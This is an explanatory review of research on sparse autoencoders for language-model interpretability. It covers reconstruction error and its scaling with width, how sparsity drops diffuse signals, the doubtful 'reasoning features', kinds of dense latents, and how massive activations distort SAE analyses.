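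In one simple case, a matrix can predict an SAE's error perfectly from the activation x. Suppose the SAE lacks a feature whose direction is a unit vector w perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned. The error is then (w·x)w, which is a linear function of x. The same holds if the SAE misses a whole subspace, whether the activations within it are sparse or Gaussian. Linearly predictable error can therefore contain both missing sparse features and dense structure.

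It could also be mere shrinkage. If every latent came out too small, the reconstruction would be a shortened copy of the activation, and the error would point the same way as the activation. Gemma Scope reconstructions are in fact about 10% shorter than the activations. But the linear error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage can't be the main explanation. (The missing 10% is weak evidence for shrinkage anyway. Leaving out a perpendicular component with a fifth of the squared length has the same effect, since √0.8 is about 0.89.)

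The length of the error is informative for a different reason. Suppose x is a sum of features along perpendicular unit directions yᵢ, where each feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of x is the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. The dot product of x with a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … gives the same sum, so a linear regression on x predicts the squared length exactly. For a Gaussian vector g with mean zero, no linear function of g predicts the squared length better than a constant does, because g and −g are equally likely and have the same length.

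Engels and colleagues used this to test what each part of the error contains. They could predict the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly, that of the linear error well, and that of the nonlinear error clearly less well. They conclude that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn.

However, this test can miss a dense component of the error. Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation in squared length of about 4.5% of the mean. A dense component like this would add a similar amount to the squared error on every token, and the regression's constant term would absorb it. The error could therefore be mostly dense even if the regression predicts its length with an R² of 0.9.

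### What larger SAEs recover

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues took the SAE with an L0 closest to 60 at each width M (the number of latents) and fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues quote the fit as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

The curve gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.31 with 16,384 latents and about 0.22 with 1,048,576. Making the sparse autoencoder 64 times as wide removes less than a third of the error. If the curve continued, reaching an FVU of 0.20 would take about 16 million latents, and reaching 0.19 would take about 850 million.

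In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the improvement came almost entirely from a drop in the linear error. At a fixed L0, the variance in the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew. At 16,384 latents the two errors were about equal, so each made up roughly 0.155 of the variance. At a million latents, the linear error would be down to about 0.065 and the nonlinear error would still be about 0.155. The same pattern held on individual tokens. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also decreased a little with width.

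Some of this pattern would appear even if the error were all of one kind. Suppose the error makes up a fraction f of the variance, is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, and has the same relative variances along different directions as the activation. The best linear prediction of the error is then f times the activation, with an R² of f. The linear error makes up f² of the total variance and the nonlinear error f(1 − f). When f falls from 0.31 to 0.22, the linear error halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, but the nonlinear error only falls from 0.21 to 0.17. Real errors are more complicated, as the cosine of 0.5 shows, and their linear part is larger. Still, a nearly constant nonlinear error doesn't have to be a separate kind of error that SAEs can't learn.

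Larger SAEs also make their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted each token's squared error under a larger SAE by multiplying its squared error under a smaller SAE by the same constant for every token. The predictions were good, but got worse as the difference in size increased. This is what we would expect if larger SAEs capture a little more of every token but leave some of the error in place.

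### Why the constant is no proof of an irreducible error

The true error curve must eventually go to zero as width grows, because the infinitely wide SAE in the footnote by Gao and colleagues has no error. The constant of 0.186 therefore can't be the variance that no SAE could ever explain, though it looks like it. It remains an open question whether the curve levels off over the range of widths that anyone could build.

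The data do not determine the curve precisely. A curve with a constant of 0.15 and an exponent of −0.20 can match the published fit at both 16,384 and a million latents, and differs from it by only about half a percentage point in between. The SAEs in the fit have slightly different values of L0, which could easily hide a difference that small.

An error that shrinks very slowly can also look constant. With the exponent of −0.04 for Gaussian noise, increasing the width 64-fold would remove only 15% of the error. A fit to a mixture of sparse features and such noise would therefore produce a power law for the features and a nearly constant term for the noise.

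The constant that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 also depended on the number of active latents (L0). It fell from about 0.20 with 32 active latents to 0.19 with 60 and 0.18 with 128. The value at 60 is very close to the one for Gemma 2 9B, but this may be a coincidence, since the models and the SAE designs were different. Because the constant changes with L0, it depends on both the activations and the method, and it can't by itself give the size of a dense component in the network.

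### Can better methods shrink the nonlinear error?

If the nonlinear error consists of features that the SAE happened to miss, a new SAE trained on that error should find them. Engels and colleagues tested this with the 16,384-latent SAE, whose linear and nonlinear errors are about the same size. They trained a new SAE on each error, using about 100 million tokens for each. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Automated interpretability scores were about five percentage points higher for the linear error.

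The differences are in the direction that Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small. Both SAEs did badly compared with the original, which left about 31% of the variance of the full activations unexplained. This is evidence that the whole error is harder to represent sparsely than the activations were, but only weak evidence that its two parts differ in kind. Relative to their size, the two parts also damaged the model's predictions about equally.

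A better encoder didn't help much either. An SAE's encoder selects the active latents with a single matrix multiplication and a threshold, so it may select the wrong ones even if the dictionary contains the right directions. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds one latent at a time and readjusts the values of the earlier ones. With the same number of active latents, the total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The encoder's selection is apparently not the main source of the nonlinear error, although gradient pursuit is greedy and could make similar mistakes. The experiment also doesn't test whether the dictionary is bad, since the dictionary stayed the same.

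Information from earlier in the network helped somewhat more. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream at layer 19, the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Gemma Scope has a separate SAE for each of these three components. Their reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6% to 10% of the total error, so they contain only a small part of what the layer 20 SAE misses.

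The SAE's output predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the nonlinear error is what remains of x − SAE(x) after subtracting a prediction based on x, so it depends on SAE(x) almost by construction.

### Rare features, fitting errors and curved features

Several explanations of the error don't require any dense component. The simplest is that the SAE has too few latents for the number of features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes the case where each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. If the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the best SAE with N latents learns the N most common features and leaves an error proportional to N^(−α). Rare features can therefore produce a power law like the one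 for Gemma, but in this model the curve has no constant term.

Fitting errors may also explain part of what SAEs miss. The L1 penalty makes the value of every active latent too small, an effect called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested for this by keeping the same latents active and re-optimising their values. On average, the values increased in SAEs with an L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs. The re-optimised values improved reconstruction in both designs. Shrinkage probably matters little for the SAEs in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which use JumpReLU and TopK instead of an L1 penalty.

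Large SAEs also contain dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' SAEs were dead. Countermeasures reduced this to 7% in their SAE with 16 million latents, but in an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million ever activated. An SAE can therefore use far fewer directions than its nominal width, which matters when fitting a curve as a function of width.

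Training can also stop while the reconstruction error still contains a learnable feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which small changes to a dictionary don't improve it. A feature can stay out of such a dictionary if it varies widely enough while the existing latents are off. The conditions hold on the SAE's training data but can fail on other data. For an SAE trained on web text, the clearest failures came from latents that responded to formatting in web text but to whitespace in code. The error on code then contained structure that a better dictionary could have used.

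An SAE can have faults that don't show up in its reconstruction error. In feature absorption, a latent for a general property fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents that property instead. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B for words that begin with S, which did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" supplied the first-letter information instead. The reconstruction can still be perfect, but anyone who relied on the latent for S would be misled.

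Curved features can make a low-dimensional signal look as if it needed a large dictionary. If a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, two perpendicular axes describe the circle exactly. An SAE needs four latents to represent these axes, because latents can't be negative, and two of the four are active for most points. It could instead cover the circle with many directions and use one active latent per point. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius, and with 24 it is about 0.6%. A penalty on active latents can favor this tiling, even though the extra latents don't correspond to new features.

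Michaud and colleagues worried that SAEs might use most of their latents this way. In their model, the loss on each curved feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, a wider SAE finds new features at a steady rate. If β is smaller, extra latents accumulate on the common curved features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

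The exponent β can be very small. It was about 0.05 for SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. With this exponent, increasing the width 64-fold reduces the loss by less than a fifth. Such a slow decline, like noise, could easily be mistaken for a constant in a fit. Shi and colleagues add that curvature alone doesn't imply that some error will remain at infinite width.

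However, there is reason to doubt that tiling causes much of the error in practice. The spheres in these experiments had a fixed radius, whereas a real feature can usually be weak or strong. Olah's account of linear representation requires this variation, so that each point on a curve becomes a ray along which the feature gets stronger. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs learned a set of axes and stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension.

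Tiling should also produce nearly parallel latents, since neighbours on the same curve would point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, they looked at latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, and in every pair the neighbour was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. A larger share of latents were nearly parallel for Inception-v1, an older vision model, but these may just be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling affects real SAEs, since nobody knows the frequencies or shapes of the true features.

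How an SAE treats a curve also depends on L0, the number of latents active at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested SAEs on mixtures of known curved features in 128 dimensions. With few active latents, the SAEs split each curve among unrelated groups of latents. With an intermediate number, a compact group spanned the curve's subspace. With more, different latents could specialise in different regions of the curve. An error due to curvature might therefore disappear at a different L0, which we wouldn't expect of an error due to noise that fills the whole space.

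### A sparse part plus a dense part

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues propose a model in which only some of what a network represents is sparse:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

The yᵢ are feature directions, and only a few of the weights wᵢ are nonzero for any one token. Dense(x) is everything that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional subspace. It could be Gaussian noise, or a signal that the network uses but represents in some other way.

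An SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, though not perfectly. If its versions of the weights and directions are ŵᵢ and ŷᵢ, its error is

e(x) = Dense(x) + Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Σ wᵢyᵢ

where the first sum runs over the m features that the SAE has learned and the second over those it hasn't. Engels and colleagues call the first sum the introduced error, because the SAE itself creates it.

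The model accounts for most of the observations. As the SAE grows wider, the sum over unlearned features shrinks and the other two terms stay about the same. The total error therefore levels off, and large and small SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly. The error also becomes harder to predict from the activation, because the part due to unlearned features was the easiest to predict.

The model also gives an estimate of the dense component if we make two more assumptions. The first is that no linear function of the activation predicts any of the introduced error. The second is that the dense component and the unlearned features occupy dimensions that the learned features don't use. The nonlinear error is then exactly the introduced error, and the linear error that remains at very large widths is the dense component. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total error levels off at 0.186 and the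 nonlinear error is about 0.155. The dense component would therefore make up only about 3% of the variance, and the SAE itself would introduce most of the error that remains at large widths.

This estimate isn't very reliable, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers that both depend on extrapolation. The method also assumes that the dense component and the sparse features occupy separate dimensions, which is doubtful if the component really is dense. If they share dimensions, a linear regression can predict only part of the dense component, and the method wrongly counts the rest as introduced error. The true dense component could then be much larger than 3%.

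Engels and colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew the answer. In place of the activation, they used the output of an SAE, which is a sparse sum of known directions, and passed it through the same SAE again. They added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate the dense component and noise to the output to simulate the introduced error. They also hid some of the latents to simulate a smaller SAE. The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate was only weakly correlated with the other noise (0.10 and 0.14).

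However, the method failed on other artificial data, in which each input was a sum of about 100 directions drawn from 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. The estimate of the nonlinear error should have been the same at every simulated width, but it followed a parabola. Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions lack some structure that real features have. They may well be right, and other researchers have also found that random directions are poor substitutes for activations. But it means that the method works if the true features resemble SAE latents, and whether they do is part of what we want to find out.

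The model also allows Dense(x) to be anything that isn't sparse, so these regressions can't distinguish a dense component that the network uses from meaningless noise.

### How a sparsity rule drops a diffuse signal

An SAE can lose a dense signal even if its dictionary contains all the right directions. Suppose an activation has two parts with equal energy (average squared length). One part lies along a single direction and has a value of 1. The other is Gaussian and spreads over 1,000 perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 1/1,000 and therefore a standard deviation of about 0.032.

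A hard threshold of 0.1 sets every value of smaller magnitude to zero and leaves the others alone. The single direction passes unchanged. A value in the diffuse part survives only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero, and on average only one or two of the thousand do. They carry about 2% of the diffuse energy. The resulting code is sparse, with two or three active entries, but it has lost nearly half of the signal's energy.

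Other sparsity rules give different numbers with the same two parts:

| Rule | Active entries | Energy kept from the single direction | Energy kept from the diffuse part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold at 0.1 | 2–3 | 100% | 2% |
| L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 | 2–3 | 81% | 0.02% |
| The 32 largest entries | 32 | 100% | 20% |
| The 125 largest entries | 125 | 100% | 50% |

The L1 penalty does worst because it also subtracts 0.1 from every value it doesn't set to zero. Keeping only the largest entries does better, but recovering half of the diffuse energy still takes 125 of them.

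The diffuse part might be noise, and engineers use thresholds to remove noise from signals. But if it carries information, the SAE's latents won't represent that information, and a researcher who looks only at the latents will attribute everything to the single direction.

### The search for reasoning features

This may have happened in research on how language models reason. Several groups have run SAEs on step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text, then interpreted the latents that are more active on the reasoning as reasoning features. This method can't distinguish a latent that tracks reasoning from one that responds to words like "wait" and "let's", which are also more common in reasoning text.

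Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes an SAE favour the words. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as a recurring word. The vector g is Gaussian and spreads over k − 1 other perpendicular directions. It represents the many ways of carrying out the same kind of reasoning, with different phrasing or a different division into steps. The SAE gets the best possible dictionary, which consists of all k directions.

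An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks the cue by λ/2, as it does any active latent. The average energy that the code keeps from the diffuse part is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The bound falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the numbers in the table above, u is 3.16 and the bound is 0.17%, compared with the exact value of 0.02%. For TopK, the share of the diffuse energy that survives is at most

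(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) × K/(k − 1)

where K is the number of active latents. To keep a fixed share, K has to grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their experiments and don't claim it describes how SAEs learn. A real SAE doesn't have a perfect dictionary, and it could devote latents to common ways of reasoning if there are any. The Gaussian is also an assumption. If reasoning used only a few of many directions at a time, an SAE could represent it well.

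The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data, using six open models, mostly from Google's Gemma family. The reasoning text came from a set of difficult mathematics problems and a set of more general questions, both with worked-out answers. For each combination, the researchers selected the 100 latents whose peak activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. The average difference was large, between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations in the main experiments.

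For each latent, they then took a few of the words or short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the latents became significantly more active. This count is fairly generous because it includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the best of several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the latents showed effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. A latent that responds to "wait" may also respond to other things, so this test alone doesn't show that the word is all it detects.

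The latents that didn't respond to inserted words were given a harder test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined the texts that activated a latent and guessed what it detected. It then tried to write non-reasoning text that would activate the latent, and to rephrase real reasoning so that the latent would not activate. It had up to ten rounds to find examples of both kinds. Non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if the activation reached half of the maximum on the original reasoning texts, and rephrased reasoning counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

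None of the 248 latents passed. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something other than reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". They activated when these phrases appeared in text without reasoning, and did not activate when the same reasoning was reworded.

This is good evidence against interpreting any of these latents as a detector of reasoning. The score of zero out of 248 is harder to interpret, because an adversary with ten attempts might find exceptions for almost any latent. Running the same test on latents with an uncontroversial meaning, such as one for a particular city, would give a useful baseline.

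Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B while the model answered test questions. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%. On competition mathematics, its accuracy fell for two of the latents and stayed the same for the third. They give these results little weight, because amplifying a latent can change a model's style and its score even if the latent has nothing to do with reasoning.

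The experiments are consistent with sparse codes keeping the cue and losing the diffuse part, but they don't show that a diffuse part exists. The result would be the same if reasoning were spread over many ordinary latents that each respond to something narrower, or if the network represented it nonlinearly. Ma and colleagues mention both possibilities. One could tell these explanations apart by testing whether the reconstruction error alone distinguishes real reasoning from text that only contains the same phrases. If it does, and the latents taken together do not, the SAE has left out something important about reasoning.

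## Why are some learned features active on much of the text?

SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, but an SAE usually ends up with some that are active on 10–50% of tokens. Some researchers have treated these dense latents as a training artifact and added penalties to remove them. Others suspected that the network itself contains signals that are present most of the time. If so, the dense latents would be the easiest part of its non-sparse structure to study.

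### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the two explanations against each other. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25, counting from zero) and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens). They then set every activation's component in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the result. If SAEs produced dense latents whatever the data, the new one should have learned them from the remaining directions, but it learned almost none. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, as a control, the retrained SAE learned many more dense latents. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

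Dense latents are not a sign of unfinished training either. Their number settled within about 100,000 steps and then stayed stable.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from particular directions in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that the network uses each of those directions for a single dense signal. The control matched the number of latents but not their variance, and a latent that is active on a third of tokens usually carries more variance than one that is rarely active. Many sparse features that overlap in a few high-variance directions might also produce dense latents, and removing those directions would eliminate these latents just as reliably. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

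A dense latent can reflect the SAE's settings as well as the data, as the GPT-2 SAE with 512 active latents showed.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most of the densest latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. If eᵢ is the row of encoder weights for latent i and dᵢ is its dictionary direction, the score is

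sᵢ = the largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

If two latents are exactly opposite, both cosines are −1, so the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for identical pairs and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in another layer of Gemma, in GPT-2 small, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

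The pairs of opposite latents exist because latents can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions around a middle value needs one latent for each direction. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell works out when this split is optimal for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Suppose the data are single numbers x and the SAE has an offset c. When the penalty is small, the SAE reconstructs x almost exactly, which requires a total activation of |x − c|. This is smallest on average when c is the median of x. If x sits at its minimum more than half the time, as a sparse feature does when it is off, the median is that minimum. All other values are then above the median, and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and the best SAE uses two opposite latents, each active at most half the time.

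This fits the observed range of 10–50%, although the proof doesn't cover TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that exceed the upper limit and are active on more than 90% of tokens. One, labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", was active on over 96%. Labels like this are based on the passages where a latent activates most strongly, so they can be badly wrong about a latent that is nearly always active.

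An SAE that allows negative values needs only one latent to represent a direction and its opposite. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes such an SAE, which keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, and reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU on probing and steering tasks in four language models. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK did in Pythia-160M and a vision model. The difference may be due to the training procedures. An antipodal pair is still best read as one signed quantity, so counting the two latents separately overstates the number of dense signals.

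### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then tried to find out what dense latents represent. They used a ready-made Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and sorted the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests.

| Class | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from a text boundary | sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text throughout |
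| Meaningful-word | the token's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active (AUC above 0.75) | early layers |
| Context-binding | more than 75% of the changes due to steering go in the expected direction | middle layers |
| Nullspace | more than 0.2 of the encoder's norm lies in directions that barely affect the output scores | last layers |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses start with the same character | last layer |
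| Principal-component | cosine above 0.75 with PC1, the direction of greatest variance | many layers |

Position is the most convincing example of a dense signal, because every token has a position. Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 passages onto each dense latent's direction and compared the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, so latents for sentence position and paragraph position are hard to tell apart. But one paragraph latent didn't respond to extra line breaks inserted within a paragraph, which suggests it tracks real paragraphs and not just formatting.

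The test of the meaningful-word latents used about 200,000 tokens of text with labelled parts of speech. Individual categories such as "verb" predicted the latents' activity poorly. A combined category of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The distinction between content words and words like "the" and "of" splits all tokens into two large groups, so a latent that represents it has to be dense.

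Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token. One latent in the last layer was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents in that layer were dense. The rest included latents for longer beginnings such as "br", some of them active on less than 1% of tokens. The SAE appears to have split the same kind of information between frequently and rarely active latents, so the 10% cutoff doesn't mark a natural boundary here.

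The 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so there were about a hundred in total. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar number, under eighty, in a dictionary eight times as large. The two SAEs come from different experiments, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if dense latents cover a subspace of fixed size.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

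Some dense latents in the middle layers are active on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. A pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call these latents context-binding and suggest that such a pair works like a register that stores whichever topic is currently active.

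To test this idea, they gave Gemma at least the first 400 tokens of a text and let it continue. They then generated two more continuations, one steered towards each latent of a pair. To steer the model, they removed the component of the activation in the plane of the two latents and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation resembled the passages in that text where the first latent had been active, those where the second had been, or neither clearly.

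The score was the share of changed judgements that went in the intended direction. If steering had no effect, it would be about half. Several pairs scored above 75%, and one in layer 13 reached 81.5%. Sun and colleagues considered only pairs with at least 40 changed judgements, and with 40 judgements, a score above 75% would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The directions therefore affect what the model writes about.

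It is less clear that the latents' meaning changes with the text. For the best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" 53–80% of the time when it compared the continuations with passages from other texts, and 2–5% of the time when the passages came from the same text. But a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble passages about healthcare, even if the latent has one abstract meaning in both, such as "background information". Sun and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a general property that is hard to put into words. A stronger test would copy the component along a pair's direction from one text into another. If the register hypothesis is right, this should bring up the second text's own topics.

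If this explanation is right, these latents can't be labelled in the usual way, from a list of the passages that activate them. Their meaning also depends on what the model has stored in them for the current text.

### Latents that control confidence

The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Some directions of the activation hardly affect these scores, and together they form an approximate nullspace. These directions account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length, even though one would expect an efficient network to leave them empty.

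At layer 25, 99.6% of latents had less than 0.2 of their encoder's norm in the ten directions with the weakest effect. A random direction would have about 0.07. Three quarters of the remaining 0.4% were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer. They were hard to interpret from the text that activated them, and they mostly promoted tokens that the model had rarely seen in training.

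These directions can still influence the output through normalisation. Just before the unembedding, Gemma applies RMSNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard size. Adding a large component in the nullspace makes the activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks the components that determine the scores. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the extra component doubles the activation's length, the difference falls to 1 and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still more likely, but the prediction has higher entropy.

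Sun and colleagues tested for this mechanism by replacing the component along each nullspace latent's direction with a constant. For some latents, this changed the output entropy much more than it did for a control group of 50 random latents. The effect was particularly large for one latent, whose removal made the model more confident. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held RMSNorm's scaling factor at its original value. The activation of this latent and its antipodal partner also correlated strongly with output entropy.

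This is the best causal evidence for any of the six classes, because it shows both an effect and how that effect reaches the output. But it applies to only some of the nullspace latents. Others had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents may track something else, such as the attention sinks described below.

### The dense latents that remain unexplained

The last class explains little. In most layers, an antipodal pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, but Sun and colleagues couldn't easily say what it represents. They also found that most of the other dense latents had little of their length in the top five principal components, so dense latents don't all exist to reconstruct the few directions with the most variance.

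The six classes together explain fewer than half of the dense latents. The cutoffs are also fairly generous. A latent can count as a position latent with a rank correlation of 0.4, which means position accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranks and most of the latent's behaviour is unexplained.

Part of the difficulty may be that dense latents needn't line up with the network's own dense signals. Sparsity helps an SAE find the right axes because the wrong ones need more active latents. But if two signals are both present on nearly every token, a rotated pair of axes reconstructs them equally well and is hardly less sparse, much as in the Gaussian population earlier. The SAE may then recover the right subspace but learn latents that mix the signals. These subspaces largely overlap across layers 0–4 and again across layers 10–22, while those of the last few layers differ from both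 groups. Studying a whole subspace may therefore be more productive than labelling each latent in it.

Latents that account for much of the activation also tend to be somewhat harder to interpret. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. They then gave a language model a description of each latent and had it order three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Over more than 600 SAEs, the model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with one time in six for guessing. The difference persisted among latents that were active equally often, so density alone doesn't cause it. But it is small, and it wasn't significant for JumpReLU SAEs, the kind that Sun and colleagues mainly studied.

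Zhang and Wang also found that the top quarter had more near-duplicate directions. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74 but were hardly ever active on the same token. Adding either direction to the activations in a set of test prompts raised the score of the same next word. An SAE can apparently divide one common signal among several latents that are each active in a different context. A count of dense latents would miss such a signal, because none of those latents has to be dense.

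### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few extreme tokens can also make a direction dominate the variance. An attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens holds useful information for the head. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in 2024. Early MLP blocks help create them by writing enormous values, called massive activations, into a few coordinates at those positions.

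A few tokens with a very large component in one direction can account for most of the variance. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and one token in a hundred has an extra component of length 50 in a fixed direction. That component adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² ≈ 25 to the variance, or about 96% of the new total.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models from five families. The models acquire this concentration of variance in training. PC1 held 93% of the variance in the fourth layer of Pythia-160M, but about 4–5% in copies with random weights.

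Leaving out the first token of each passage reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 small and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. PC1 is therefore hardly a dense signal in these two models, since nearly all of its variance comes from one position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, its share stayed at 99.7% because later tokens also have massive activations.

Delisle and Tan also replaced the component along PC1 with its average and measured cross-entropy, which increases when predictions get worse. It rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. When they used a separate average for each token position, cross-entropy stayed at 3.93 in GPT-2 and 2.60 in Llama. These two models depend on the massive activation being in the right place, but its exact value seems to carry almost no information about the text. In Qwen, cross-entropy still rose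 to 4.44 with separate averages, presumably because the positions of its later massive activations vary.

Massive activations can also distort the labels of ordinary latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a latent for coffee that was about as active on the marker at the start of every text as on passages about coffee.

### Different training runs rebuild PC1 differently

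An SAE could represent PC1 with one latent, or an antipodal pair, but it often uses many latents that each point only partly along it. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u a perpendicular direction, both of unit length. Two latents with directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

reconstruct the vector av exactly if both have the value a/(2 cos θ), because their components along u cancel. Any angle θ below 90 degrees works, and so does any perpendicular direction u. The TopK objective has no preference among these solutions as long as there are enough active latents to spare, so the outcome depends on the random starting point. Delisle and Tan call the latents that share PC1 in this way tiles. They found 38 to 106 of them per model, about 1% of the latents in use.

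Tiles can look extremely important when researchers measure importance by zeroing one latent at a time. At θ = 60 degrees, removing d₁ leaves a squared error of a², as much as removing both latents. Three quarters of this error is along u, where the original activation had no component, because d₂'s component along u is no longer cancelled. In GPT-2, zeroing a single latent could raise perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, by 17%. For the 50 most important latents in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, removing only the part perpendicular to PC1 caused 88–100% of the damage, so most of their apparent importance came from this lost cancellation.

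Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds. They counted a latent as recurring if another SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 failed to recur in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Results were similar in four other models. This would be worrying for anyone who ranks latents by importance to choose which to study, since the top latents would mostly reflect the random seed.

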